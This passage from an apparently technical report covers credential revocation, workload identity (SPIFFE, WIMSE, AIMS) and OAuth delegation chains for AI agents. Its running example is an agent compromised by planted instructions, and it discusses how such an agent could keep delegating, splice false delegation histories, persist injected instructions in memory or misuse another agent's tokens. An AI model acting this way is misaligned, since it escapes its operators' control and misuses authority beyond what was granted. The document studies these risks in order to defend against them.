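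An attacker who stole the provider's credentials for managing the stream could also remove C from the list of subjects, or delete the stream, just before misusing C's token. The profile limits this risk by requiring access tokens that last no more than 60 minutes, with separate permissions for reading and changing the stream's settings. The framework also lets a transmitter keep sending events about a subject for some time after its removal.

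Neither protection helps if an attacker controls the company's issuer, because the signatures will be genuine. The receiver's freedom to ignore events is useful in that case. The provider could act at once on an event about one agent but ask for confirmation by telephone before it cuts off all of a customer's agents. This would slow a legitimate mass revocation, so the two companies need to agree in advance on the threshold for requiring confirmation.

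GitHub handles abuse differently for leaked personal access tokens, which people create for their own scripts. Anyone who finds such a token can submit it for revocation without logging in. The submitter must provide the token itself, so an attacker cannot use this service to revoke tokens they have not already obtained.

### Mass revocation and outages

One event can end all of an organisation's sessions if its subject is defined broadly enough. This is useful when the company's issuer has been compromised, but a mistake in one field could also end every session by accident. The company should require a second administrator to approve any event that does not name an individual agent.

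Backman and colleagues warn that a flood of invalid events could overload a receiver, because checking signatures takes computing power. They suggest authenticating the sender's connection before checking any signatures, and limiting how many events each sender may submit. Senders should also wait before resending, so that a receiver recovering from an outage does not get every missed event at once. A strict limit could delay a genuine revocation during a flood, so the provider should set the limit for each sender separately.

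If the company's issuer is down, it cannot send revocation events, and the provider will keep accepting C's token until it expires. A provider that accepts these events should therefore still keep its tokens short-lived, particularly for an agent that can redirect customer traffic.

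## Workload identity: how an agent gets an identity it can prove

A revocation event has to name the agent it concerns, so the company can cut off C alone only if C has its own name and a credential that proves it. A shared API key provides neither. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) rejects fixed API keys for identifying agents, partly for this reason.

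They recommend workload identity, in which a running program gets an identity only after checks on the program and the machine it runs on. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed framework for this. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group writing standard formats for the credentials.

### How SPIFFE issues an identity

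Suppose the company wants to give C a SPIFFE identity. The process has five steps:

1. The company sets up a trust domain with an identity service that signs credentials. Each verifier gets the service's public keys in advance.
2. An administrator chooses an identifier for C, made up of the prefix "spiffe", the trust domain's name and a path such as "agents/deployment". The administrator also writes a rule for which program, on which servers, may have it.
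3. When C starts, the identity service checks the server and the program against the rule. The evidence can come from security hardware, from the platform that started the program, or from a measurement of the program's files.
4. If the checks succeed, the service issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to C's key.
5. Before the credential expires, C requests another, and the service can repeat the checks.

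C doesn't need a password to get its first credential, so there is no permanent secret to steal. In SPIRE, the SPIFFE project's implementation, a central server checks each host, and a helper program on the host checks the processes there. The helper gets its information from the operating system or the platform, so it doesn't rely on what C's runtime reports about itself. But an attacker who controls the whole host also controls the helper.

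Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to each operator and suggest using several independent ones where the risk is high. C installs software, so if a rule checks only where a program's file is stored, C could put its own program there and obtain another agent's identity.

SPIFFE credentials come in three formats: a certificate, a token that requires proof of a private key, and a bearer token, which gives the least protection against theft.

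### WIMSE credentials and proof tokens

*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines two credential formats. A workload identity token travels inside a request, and a workload identity certificate is mainly for setting up an encrypted connection. Each contains exactly one identifier and the workload's public key. The draft suggests renewing tokens "on the order of hours", and its sample token lasts 60 minutes.

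A service must not accept an identity token by itself. The sender also has to prove that it holds the matching private key, and one way is the proof token that Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026) define in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*. When C asks the deployment service to install a program, the exchange works as follows:

1. C creates a proof token containing the service's address, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of C's identity token.
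2. C signs the proof token with its private key and sends both tokens with the request.
3. The service checks the identity token's expiry time and checks its signature against the trust domain's public keys.
4. The service takes C's public key from the identity token and uses it to check the signature on the proof token.
5. The service confirms that the address is its own, that the hash matches and that the proof token has not expired. It should also check that it has not seen the unique number before.

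In simplified form, the signature is s = Sign(k, a ‖ t ‖ n ‖ H(W)), where k is C's private key, a the address, t the expiry time, n the unique number and W the identity token. A thief without k cannot compute s. But a thief who copies both tokens can repeat the request at the same address until the proof expires, typically within minutes, if the service doesn't detect that n has already been used. This can happen when the service runs on several machines that don't share a record of used numbers.

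The signature does not cover the body of the request, so a compromised proxy between C and the deployment service could change which version C asked to install. WIMSE's other method, based on HTTP message signatures, also covers the body, which makes it the better choice for installation requests that pass through a proxy.

The August 2026 version of the proof token draft puts the proof in the HTTP header that normally carries an OAuth bearer token. A request can have only one such header, so a service can't use it to send both a WIMSE proof and an OAuth token in the same request. According to IETF meeting notes from July, Campbell sees OAuth as the method for calls from outside a trust domain and WIMSE as the one for calls within it. Under that division, C would use proof tokens with the company's own services and an OAuth token with D.

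If D's hosting provider also wants to check C's WIMSE identity, it must first install the public keys of the company's trust domain. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues forbid verifiers from fetching keys from an address in the token, since an attacker could put any address there. The provider can later remove the company's keys to reject all of its identities at once, which would be useful if an attacker took over the company's identity service.

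### The AIMS model for agents

Kasselman and colleagues combine these credentials with OAuth and the Shared Signals Framework in a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which the WIMSE group has since adopted as a working draft. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools. Four of their rules bear directly on revocation:

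- Each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity.
- The agent's credentials tie the identifier to a key. They must have an expiry time and should be short-lived.
- The agent uses these credentials, not a fixed client secret, to authenticate to the OAuth issuer. The access token it receives names the agent and, if it is acting for someone else, that person or system.
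- The language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to any others needed for its tools.

Following the rule about the language model takes more than keeping tokens out of the prompt. If C's private key is in a file and C's model can run shell commands that read it, the model can still get the key. In June 2026 Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of the WIMSE credentials draft, asked for the rule in a review of an earlier text, because the model is the part of an agent most exposed to planted instructions. Bu (2026), replying in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, suggested going further by putting the keys behind a separate component, much like a credential broker, that can reject the model's requests.

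To use a service that doesn't accept workload credentials, an agent has to present its identity and receive a credential for that service in exchange. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) meeting, two of the draft's authors pointed to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake for this kind of exchange, called workload identity federation. It could replace the API keys that A, B and C hold for the language model. The outside monitoring service accepts only an API key, so C still needs a broker for that service.

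Under AIMS's provisions for monitoring and remediation, any participant may subscribe to Shared Signals events. A participant that learns of a revocation should respond, for example by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens or reducing privileges, and must enforce the change "without undue delay". It must also stop using any saved decision or token that is no longer valid. But the draft sets no time limit. Because subscribing is optional, a service that never subscribed can keep accepting C until C's credentials expire.

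Operators must keep tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions and of later changes to access, and should be able to reconstruct the full sequence of calls in a task. If A has followed planted instructions, the company could use these logs to find the installations that A requested through C.

The draft is weaker on how an agent's identity ends. It describes how an agent gets its first credential and renews it, but has no step for retiring the agent. Sheffer had asked for a retirement step, even if it only meant ending renewal, and for guidance on how long to keep a retired identifier on record for investigators, but the July version includes neither.

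### Short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. To cut off C, the company tells its identity service to refuse C's next renewal. C's current credential works until it expires, so the revocation delay is mostly the credential's remaining lifetime. This method doesn't depend on C's runtime or require a message to reach the verifiers.

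That delay applies only to services that check the identity itself. C can also use its identity to obtain OAuth access tokens, which have their own lifetimes. Suppose C receives an identity credential at 12:00, and the company blocks renewal at 12:02 but does nothing else. Just before the credential expires, C uses it to get a 60-minute access token.

| | 5-minute identity credential | 60-minute identity credential |
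|---|---|---|
| C can prove its identity until | 12:05 | 13:00 |
| Delay at services that check the identity | 3 minutes | 58 minutes |
| C's last access token works until | 13:05 | 14:00 |
| Delay at services that check only the access token | 63 minutes | 118 minutes |

Cutting the identity's lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 therefore makes much less difference if the access tokens still last an hour. The company should block C at the OAuth issuer at the same time, so that C cannot get more tokens after 12:02. The issuer could also make each access token expire no later than the identity credential C used to get it. The delay at both kinds of service would then be 3 minutes with the 5-minute lifetime and 58 minutes with the 60-minute one.

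Programs usually renew credentials early so that a short outage does not interrupt their work, and this lengthens the typical revocation delay. If C renews halfway through each credential's life, the credential it holds always has at least half its lifetime left. If the decision to revoke comes at a random moment, the average delay is three quarters of the lifetime, or 3.75 minutes for a 5-minute credential and 45 minutes for a 60-minute one. As with short-lived access tokens, a shorter lifetime reduces tolerance for outages. C could keep working through an identity service outage of up to 2.5 minutes with the 5-minute credential, compared with 30 minutes with the 60-minute one.

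Open connections can last longer than either credential. When C uses a certificate to connect to a service, each side checks the other's certificate during setup. If C connects at 12:04 and its certificate expires at 12:05, the connection can stay open, and C can keep sending requests over it unless the service checks again. Services should close each connection when the client's certificate expires, or at least limit how long a connection can last. They should also close C's connections when they receive a revocation event for C.

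Proof tokens avoid part of this problem because the service checks one with every request, and C must not use its key after the identity token expires. But a single request can start a data stream that runs for hours. Sheffer asked how the AIMS model applies to long-lived streams, and the July version doesn't address them.

Short lifetimes are most useful as a fallback for lost revocation messages. At the pace of the worker agents in Deochake's heartbeat test, C could make about 720 calls in 3 minutes, so the deployment service should still check C's status before each installation.

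### Copies, changed agents and sub-agents

The AIMS model is simplest when one program with one key does one job, but many agents don't fit that description.

The company might run 20 copies of C under one identifier to handle more work. If an attacker compromises one copy, refusing to renew tokens for that identifier stops all 20. WIMSE identity tokens can have a serial number, which would let a verifier reject one copy's token, but the number is optional and some systems that issue tokens don't support it. The compromised copy could also get a token with a new number by renewing, unless the identity service can tell the copies apart.

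Separate identifiers solve this, but the company has to decide on them in advance. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues require the identifier in a credential to be the one that verifiers use for access decisions, and they forbid adding a second workload identifier for the individual copy. The company could give each copy of C its own identifier, or run one group of copies for A's work and another for B's so it can revoke each group's credentials separately. It would then have more rules to maintain and less freedom to move spare capacity between the two groups.

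An agent can also change while its program stays the same. An ordinary program's behaviour depends mostly on its code and settings, which the identity service can check, but A's behaviour also depends on its prompt, language model and memory. The AIMS draft allows checks on configuration but does not require any particular check, so A can receive a new prompt and keep its identity. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) treats workloads as replicas only if they share their code and security-sensitive configuration. For an agent, that configuration should include the prompt and the model version.

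The identity service could compare a hash of the prompt with an approved value and refuse to issue a credential if they differ. It could check the model's version too, although the provider might change the model behind a name without any change to the company's software. Memory is harder to check, because a useful memory changes all the time. If A saved the planted instructions in its memory, a restarted copy would pass every check on its software, get a fresh credential and read the instructions again. After such an incident, the company should clear or inspect A's memory before it lets A renew its credential.

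A sub-agent may have no identity of its own. The IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* slides propose defining a workload as an "independently addressable and executable software entity". A sub-agent that A starts as a function inside its own process doesn't fit this definition, and it normally uses A's credentials. Karthik Rampalli said at the July IETF meeting that every request then appears to come from the orchestrator, here A, so the service cannot refuse the sub-agent alone. This is true even if the credential requires proof of a private key, because the sub-agent can ask the same code to sign with the same key. To revoke a sub-agent separately, the company has to run it as a separate process with its own identity, or have a component outside A add a record of which sub-agent made each request.

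Workload identity also doesn't protect against the planted instructions themselves, because the automatic checks don't cover what A has read. A's program is unmodified, its server is healthy and its key is genuine, so the identity service renews its credential and other services accept its requests. The company still has to detect the problem, and its identity service has to refuse A even though the checks succeed. Workload identity gives the company a reliable name for A, which it can use to block A and search the logs.

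### Whether an agent is a workload

These cases are part of a wider dispute over whether the standards should treat agents as workloads. In a March 2026 e-mail discussion, *Protocol view of agents* (Cao, 2026), Kasselman argued that they should, because agents get identifiers and credentials and authenticate in the same way as other workloads, and use the same authorisation protocols. Agents are less predictable, but operators can respond with narrower permissions under existing protocols. In his view, few organisations do this because large numbers of detailed rules are hard to manage, and a new protocol would have the same problem. He added that designers should think carefully before letting an unpredictable program take irreversible actions.

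Reusing existing identity tools is also practical. Lombardo recalls in *Assembly Required* that new proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles, even though the identity field had spent about two decades building tools for the purpose. For revocation, reuse means a service that can already refuse an ordinary program can refuse an agent in the same way.

Hood, in *What is an AI Agent?*, argues the opposite. He says a workload performs tasks that its developers knew when they deployed it, while an agent works out its tasks as it runs. He also says the agent persists while thousands of short-lived instances come and go, so he wants an identity that does not depend on where the software runs. He accepts that workload identity suits many products sold as agents, perhaps 75% by his estimate, because they follow fixed steps. Hood promotes a competing protocol, AGTP, so he has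 an interest in the answer.

Not knowing an agent's tasks in advance is a good reason to be careful with its permissions, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a different kind of identity. The deployment service can check that a request came from C without knowing what C will do next. A WIMSE identifier can also stay the same while individual instances start and stop, which covers much of what Hood asks for.

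Memory is a stronger reason for treating agents differently. Peter Liu of Huawei, who took part in the March discussion, considers agents to be workloads, but with two differences: their output is uncertain, and they usually keep credentials, context and memory over time, while typical cloud programs keep none. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes independent identities for agents within WIMSE. This would keep the existing formats and suits an operator who wants to revoke one agent without stopping the software that hosts it.

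The workload identity model fits least well when another company runs the agent. Sheffer pointed out that an organisation which buys or rents an agent may be unable to check its software, issue credentials to it or control when its identity ends. At the July meeting, one participant opposed the draft at that stage, saying it confused the definitions, and another doubted that software with only a client name and a secret counts as a workload.

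In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026), of Anthropic, proposes that a platform hosting agents run a separate issuer for each customer and give every agent an identifier that it never reassigns. The platform's issuer signs a statement identifying the agent, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token at the issuer that protects the service it needs to use. If the company rented a hosted version of A, its own issuer could refuse that one agent by its identifier, or stop trusting the platform's issuer and so refuse every agent that issuer identifies. Because the platform never reuses an identifier, blocking A could not later lock out an unrelated agent. But the company could not check the software itself, so it would have to trust the platform to identify each agent correctly.

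## Delegation chains: how tokens record and narrow authority that is passed on

C's workload identity proves which program is calling the deployment service, but not whose authority C is using. C works for both A and B, so if its token records where the authority came from, the service can refuse work done for A and still accept work done for B. Each agent should also pass on no more authority than the next one needs, a practice called attenuation.

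There are two main ways to build such a chain. The issuer can create a new token at every step, or an agent can make a narrower token from its own without contacting the issuer.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how an issuer replaces one token with another. The new token can express either impersonation or delegation.

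With impersonation, A gets a token that names only the release manager, so a service cannot tell the two apart. A delegation token names both and records that A is using the manager's authority.

Each issuer decides which kind of token to give. An agent that wants a delegation token has to send its own credential with the manager's token. The issuer can also require the agent to authenticate before any exchange. If the issuer doesn't require this, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

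### From the release manager to A and C

Suppose the release manager has authorised A, and A asks C to install a new version of the payment program. The chain takes four steps:

1. A sends the issuer the manager's token as the "subject token" and its own credential as the "actor token", and asks for a token it can use at C.
2. The issuer checks both and returns a token that names the manager in the "sub" (subject) field and A in the "act" (actor) field. A uses it to call C.
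3. C sends that token to the issuer as the subject token, with its own credential as the actor token, and asks for a token for the deployment service.
4. The issuer returns a token with C in the "act" field and A nested one level down.

| Token | Intended verifier | "sub" | "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's original token | Company's issuer | Release manager | None |
| A's token for C | C | Release manager | A |
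| C's token for the deployment service | Deployment service | Release manager | C, with A nested inside |

In the standard's format, the last token contains `"sub": "release-manager", "act": {"sub": "C", "act": {"sub": "A"}}`. The outermost actor, C, is the current one, and the most deeply nested, A, is the earliest.

The deployment service can see A's name but must not use it to decide whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues require a verifier to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". A service that follows the standard therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "refuse any request that passed through A" or "allow at most two agents in a chain".

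In the example, the service can still tell the two agents' work apart, because A's requests name the release manager as the subject and B's name the security manager. If one manager had authorised both agents, C's two tokens would differ only in the nested field. The company could solve this by adding a top-level field that identifies the original grant, or by having the issuer refuse the exchange in step 3, where A is still the current actor.

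Token exchange can narrow authority, but only the issuer checks that it does. C states which permissions it wants and where it will use them, and the issuer applies its own policy. If C lists read and install permissions together with the deployment and monitoring services, it is asking for both permissions at both services, so it should request a separate token for each service. The deployment service cannot tell from the new token that C's authority is narrower than A's.

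Exchanging a token also does not invalidate it, and the new token can outlast the old one. In one of the standard's examples, the new token expires 50 minutes after the old one. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether revoking the old token affects the new one, so revoking A's token may leave C's valid.

### Carrying identity to other services and companies

Three further specifications build on token exchange:

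| Specification | What goes in | What comes out | The gap it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction Tokens | An incoming request, usually with an access token | A short-lived signed token that travels with the request from service to service | Internal services would otherwise lose track of who started the request |
| Identity chaining | A token from the home issuer | A signed grant, which the other company's issuer exchanges for its own access token | The other company's services do not accept the home issuer's tokens |
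| Identity assertion grant | Proof that a user has logged in through the company's single sign-on | A signed grant for another application's issuer | Applications that share a login would otherwise each need the user's separate consent |

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) limits transaction tokens to a single trust domain. The tokens preserve the user's identity, the workload's identity and the authorisation context along the whole chain of calls. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds information about the agent to these tokens, using the existing "act" and "sub" fields.

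C needs identity chaining to reach D. Under *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), C first exchanges a token at the company's issuer for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the hosting provider's issuer. C now has one token at D for all its work. With chaining, it could get one grant that names the release manager and another that names the security manager, and the provider could issue a separate token for each. The provider could then cancel the token for A's work without interrupting B's repairs.

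The identity assertion grant would work only if the provider's issuer accepted the company's single sign-on. It is better suited to an employee's assistant that moves between office applications than to C, which may run at night with nobody logged in.

These specifications may describe an agent in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one structure for the "act" field in grants, access tokens and Transaction Tokens, so that a service could always find the actor's name in the same place.

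### Macaroons: narrowing a token without the issuer

Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, such as "test servers only" or "before 12:10".

The issuer computes s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier) from a secret key k and an identifier for the token. HMAC produces a short code from a key and a message, and nobody can compute the code without the key. To add a caveat c₁, the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The next holder can add c₂ in the same way, with s₁ as the key, but cannot remove c₁ because that would require s₀. The verifier starts from k, recomputes every code and checks that the last one matches, then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

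This is quick and needs no contact with the issuer. But every verifier must hold the key that creates the tokens, as Asor (2026) points out in *Agent Delegation Chain*. A hosting provider that could check the company's macaroons could therefore also forge them.

Biscuit, a later format, solves this with public-key signatures. The provider would need only the company's public key, which is enough to check tokens but not to create them. Biscuit expresses restrictions in a logic language, so each verifier has to run a logic engine.

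### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies the idea to agents' tool calls. Its tokens list which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and each token is tied to its holder's private key.

Suppose the company's issuer gives A a root token, valid until 14:00, for installing the payment and catalogue programs on test and production servers. A wants C to install only the payment program, and only on test servers, so A signs a new token that contains these limits, names C's public key and expires at 12:10. To use the new token, C sends the deployment service both tokens and a signed proof for the call.

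Let T₀ be the root token and T₁ to Tₙ the tokens made from it. Pᵢ is the set of calls that token i permits, eᵢ is its expiry time, hᵢ is the hash it contains, and H is a hash function. For every step after the root, the service checks that:

- Pᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₋₁, so the new token permits nothing that the previous one did not
- eᵢ ≤ eᵢ₋₁, so it does not last longer
- hᵢ = H(Tᵢ₋₁), so it belongs to that particular parent
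- its signature matches the public key named in the previous token, so that token's holder signed it.

The service also verifies the root token's signature with the issuer's public key, checks that the chain has no more steps than the root token allows, and checks that the last token permits the requested call. C's proof must cover the exact tool and arguments. If C asks to install on a production server, the service refuses, whatever C's model has read. The service must also refuse if it does not recognise a type of limit, since ignoring one would widen the authority.

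A copied proof works for about 60 seconds at the recommended settings. Niyikiza considers this acceptable for repeatable, read-only calls, but requires services to record used proofs for irreversible calls, which would include most of C's installations. Each token is 1 to 4 kilobytes, so a chain of two or more will often exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web servers allow for a request's headers. Agents should therefore send the chain in the body.

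The checks do not stop unwanted calls that stay within the limits. If C's token permits installing the payment program on test servers, planted instructions can make C install it there a hundred times.

### Which approach is easier to revoke

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme similar to Niyikiza's, in which one client signs tokens for the next. The table compares schemes of this kind with token exchange.

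| | Token exchange | Tokens narrowed by the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that authority narrows | The issuer | Every verifier |
| What a verifier can check offline | The final token's signature and contents | Every step back to the root |
| If the issuer is down | No new delegations | Delegation continues until the root token expires |
| Who learns about each delegation | The issuer, and the verifier if the token includes the history | The verifier, which sees the whole chain |
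| How the operator can stop further delegation | Refuse the next exchange | Wait for the root token to expire, or have every verifier reject it |

The last row matters most when the runtime is compromised. With token exchange, A has to return to the issuer each time it delegates, so the company can have the issuer refuse. If A holds a token it can narrow itself, it can make new tokens without the issuer. Even if the company discovers the planted instructions at 12:00, A can give C a fresh ten-minute token every ten minutes until A's root token expires at 14:00. Giving C short-lived tokens therefore does little to shorten the revocation delay for A.

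Niyikiza accepts less precise revocation in exchange for offline checking, and the draft does not cover revoking individual tokens. A root token valid for 24 hours grants authority for that whole period, even if its permissions are narrow. The draft recommends giving a root token the shortest lifetime that covers the task.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) instead involves a delegation server in every step. The server checks that each new token is narrower and can refuse immediately after a revocation. It also acts as a credential broker. Tokens last at most an hour, and Sweeney recommends 15 minutes. This design suits C's installations, which are infrequent enough for a server check each time. Holder-narrowed tokens are better for large numbers of low-risk calls, or for machines that often lose their connection.

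### Joining parts of different chains

A write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes how an attacker could create a false delegation history. Suppose A is compromised and holds both the release manager's token and a credential for a rollback agent that normally works only for the incident team. A sends the issuer the manager's token as the subject token and the rollback agent's credential as the actor token.

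Both are genuine, so the issuer's checks succeed. The standard does not require the issuer to check that they belong to the same task. The issuer signs a token stating that the rollback agent is acting for the release manager, which the manager never authorised. If the deployment service gives the rollback agent special rights in production, A may have avoided the approvals that an incident normally requires.

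The anonymous write-up relies on an AI-assisted analysis of the standard's text and reports no test on a working server. The attack needs a stolen credential or a second dishonest agent, and an issuer with strict rules on who may act for whom would reject the request. Still, the standard's rule about earlier actors is not a complete defence, because the false token also names the wrong current actor, and services are allowed to rely on that field. The false record could also lead the company to revoke the rollback agent first while A keeps working.

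There are several proposed fixes:

- The issuer can use the standard's "may_act" field, which lists who may act on a token's authority. If the manager's token lists only A, the issuer rejects the rollback agent. But this checks only the actor's identity, and does not help if a listed agent is compromised.
- The issuer can keep its own record of each delegation and compare every chain with it.
- In Sweeney's protocol, the delegation server signs a receipt for each step. The receipt names both tokens, both agents and the narrowed permissions, so a verifier can trace the chain back to the user's consent.
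- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six profiles for preserving and checking a chain across exchanges, with different amounts of disclosure.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, add a field for a verifiable record of each delegation.

Holder-narrowed tokens have a similar weakness, which Niyikiza addresses with the hash hᵢ. Suppose C holds a token from A and another from B with similar permissions, and uses A's to make a token for a helper. Without the hash, the helper could claim that its token came from B's, and so keep its access after the company revoked A's grant. The hash prevents this because it matches only A's token.

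The hash does not stop a compromised C from misusing B's token. C holds that token and its own private key, so it can make a new token from B's and use it for A's work. B can limit the damage by naming the exact program and version in the token it gives C. Running separate copies of C for A and B would prevent this misuse, as long as neither copy can reach the other's keys.

### Presenting a token to the wrong recipient

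A token that looks valid can also reach a service that was never meant to accept it. Ordinary OAuth tokens name their intended verifier, but this helps only if the verifier checks that field. The splicing write-up cites a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft Entra, CVE-2025-55241, in which a backend service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from.

Niyikiza's proof of possession has an optional field that names the recipient. Without this field, someone who captures C's proof at one service could reuse the proof at another service that accepts the same chain, tool and arguments, until the time limit runs out. The draft recommends the field wherever several services could accept the same chain. The company should always require it, because C's calls go to services under different administrators.

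In June 2026 a reviewer who signed as Neil pointed out on the OAuth mailing list that making a narrower token leaves the parent valid, and asked what would stop an agent from sending the parent back up the chain. In the example, C receives A's root token as part of the chain and could try to present it alone. The deployment service would refuse it, because the proof for that token requires A's private key. The risk is greater if A or another agent treats an incoming token as an instruction without fully checking it. The draft does not define how agents pass tokens to one another.

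### Setting the limits, and checking the designs

A delegation chain can record every step accurately and still start with too much authority. A 2025 proposal for authenticated delegation by South and colleagues addresses the start of the chain, building on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a login protocol. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and states what the agent may do. A service can then see who authorised the agent and what limits they set, but it still has to enforce those limits itself.

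Other designs choose the limits automatically. Zhou and Zhang describe two of them. One, by El Helou and colleagues, selects permissions by how closely they match the meaning of the task. The other, CAPMAS, combines this kind of selection with macaroons. Zhou and Zhang note that the selection may depend on a model, while the cryptography only prevents later steps from adding permissions. If the model gives A access to production servers for a task that needs only test servers, every later check will pass.

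Formal analysis of these designs covers only parts of them. Niyikiza is checking the narrowing rules with a model checker, a solver for numerical limits and randomised tests. The model checker has found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. The work is unfinished and comes from the company that makes the reference software, although the draft encourages others to publish their own analyses. It examines whether a token can gain authority, but not how quickly an operator can withdraw that authority.

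Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks a session's history and budgets to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its proof assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. This could be a problem for an agent such as C, which serves two others at once, because two simultaneous requests might each fit within the remaining budget but exceed it together.

### What D's company can verify

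Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out ten requirements for delegation between companies without endorsing a particular design. A receiving company should be able to check the chain from the tokens and its own saved data, without contacting the sender during each call. For the hosting provider, the division between evidence and trust looks like this:

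| Claim | What the provider can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company issued the authority | The signature matches the company's public key | That the key belonged to this company when the provider first accepted it |
| C is making the request | The sender can use C's private key, if the token requires proof | That nobody else controls C's runtime |
| The release manager authorised the work | The company's issuer says so | That the issuer identified the manager and obtained approval |
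| A passed the work to C | Signed evidence of that step, if the token includes it | With an ordinary "act" field, that the issuer recorded the chain correctly |
| Authority narrowed at each step | Every step, with holder-narrowed tokens | With token exchange, the company's issuer |
| The authority is still valid | The expiry time and the age of its revocation data | That nobody has revoked it since that data was issued |
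| The request serves the manager's purpose | Nothing | The company's controls over A and C |

Some trust at first contact is unavoidable. Reece explains that a provider can download a company's key automatically, but something outside the protocol has to connect that key to the real company. The provider needs to do this only once, because the company can use its old key to vouch for the next one. A hosting provider could naturally make the connection through the contract and the customer account.

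McGuinness observes in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that without signed evidence from earlier steps, a verifier must trust that the current issuer preserved the chain. The provider may not need that evidence if its contract makes the company responsible for everything C does. It can then treat C as its only counterpart and let the company investigate A. Signed evidence is more useful when the chain crosses a third company, or when the two companies later disagree about who ordered a change.

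Even a valid chain does not show that D should carry out the request. Reece distinguishes checking whether C may perform this kind of action from checking whether the person behind the request is entitled to this particular resource. Suppose C may redirect traffic for any of the company's websites, but the release manager is responsible only for the catalogue site. If D checks only C's permission, instructions planted in A could lead C to request a redirect of the payment site, and D would carry it out. D therefore needs the manager's identity and a record of which sites each manager controls.

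The chain also doesn't matter if C has another way in, such as an old administrator password for the provider's control panel. Reece excludes this case from the requirements, so the company has to remove such credentials and the provider should refuse them for agents.

Reece would require a person to approve the riskiest actions at the moment of execution. The requirement must stay in the delegated authority at every step, so that neither A nor C can drop it. The approval must cover the exact action and work only once. D could then verify that the release manager had approved this redirection, but not that the manager understood it.

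A full chain gives the provider more evidence, but Niyikiza warns that it can also reveal how a company organises its agents, which tools they use and what they are working on. Prasad and colleagues' profiles include options to disclose only part of the chain. The company could reveal C and the release manager to D and keep A's name only in its own records. If it later had to cut off A's work, it would need to identify the token to the provider another way, such as by its serial number.

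## Revoking one delegation, and the work already under way

To cut off A, the company has to withdraw a delegation in a chain that leads to C and D, but B's authority reaches C and D too. The company therefore has to decide which agents should lose their authority and find out whether work they have already started can still take effect. A wrong decision could stop B's repairs or leave D with authority it should have lost. If the company misses a queued installation, the installation could go ahead an hour after everyone believes the incident is over.

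### Who should lose authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as a graph. Each agent is a node, each delegation is an edge from the giver to the receiver, and authority starts at the roots. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations connects it to a root. Withdrawing a delegation should remove exactly the agents that have no path left:

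T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph, e is the withdrawn delegation, reach(G) is the set of agents a root can reach, and the backslash means "without". An agent belongs to T only if every path from a root to it uses e.

In the example, the two managers are the roots. If the company withdraws A's delegation to C, the path from the security manager through B to C and D remains, so T is empty. A can no longer pass work to C, but C and D can keep working for B.

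Simpler rules give different results. A tree cascade revokes the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. A cascade confined to one organisation does the same but stops at the organisation's border.

| Delegation withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Tree cascade revokes | Cascade within the company revokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | Nobody | C and D | C |
| Release manager to A | A | A, C and D | A and C |
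| A to C and B to C | C and D | C and D | C |

The tree cascade stops B's repairs in the first two cases. The cascade within the company also stops them, and in the third case it leaves D with authority that came only through C. Leaving D with that authority is an easy mistake to make because companies usually manage revocation separately. An OAuth issuer, for example, cancels only its own tokens.

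The company has to apply the formula to each permission separately. Suppose A's delegation lets C install the catalogue program and B's lets it install only the payment program. C would appear to keep both rights after losing A's delegation if the graph didn't distinguish between the two permissions. VERA's records include the resource and the action, so they can support a separate calculation for each permission.

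If an attacker has stolen C's private key, the company should revoke C itself rather than withdraw one delegation, since the attacker can use B's delegation too. South warns that a revoked agent may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, so the company should remove those as well if it never wants to use C again.

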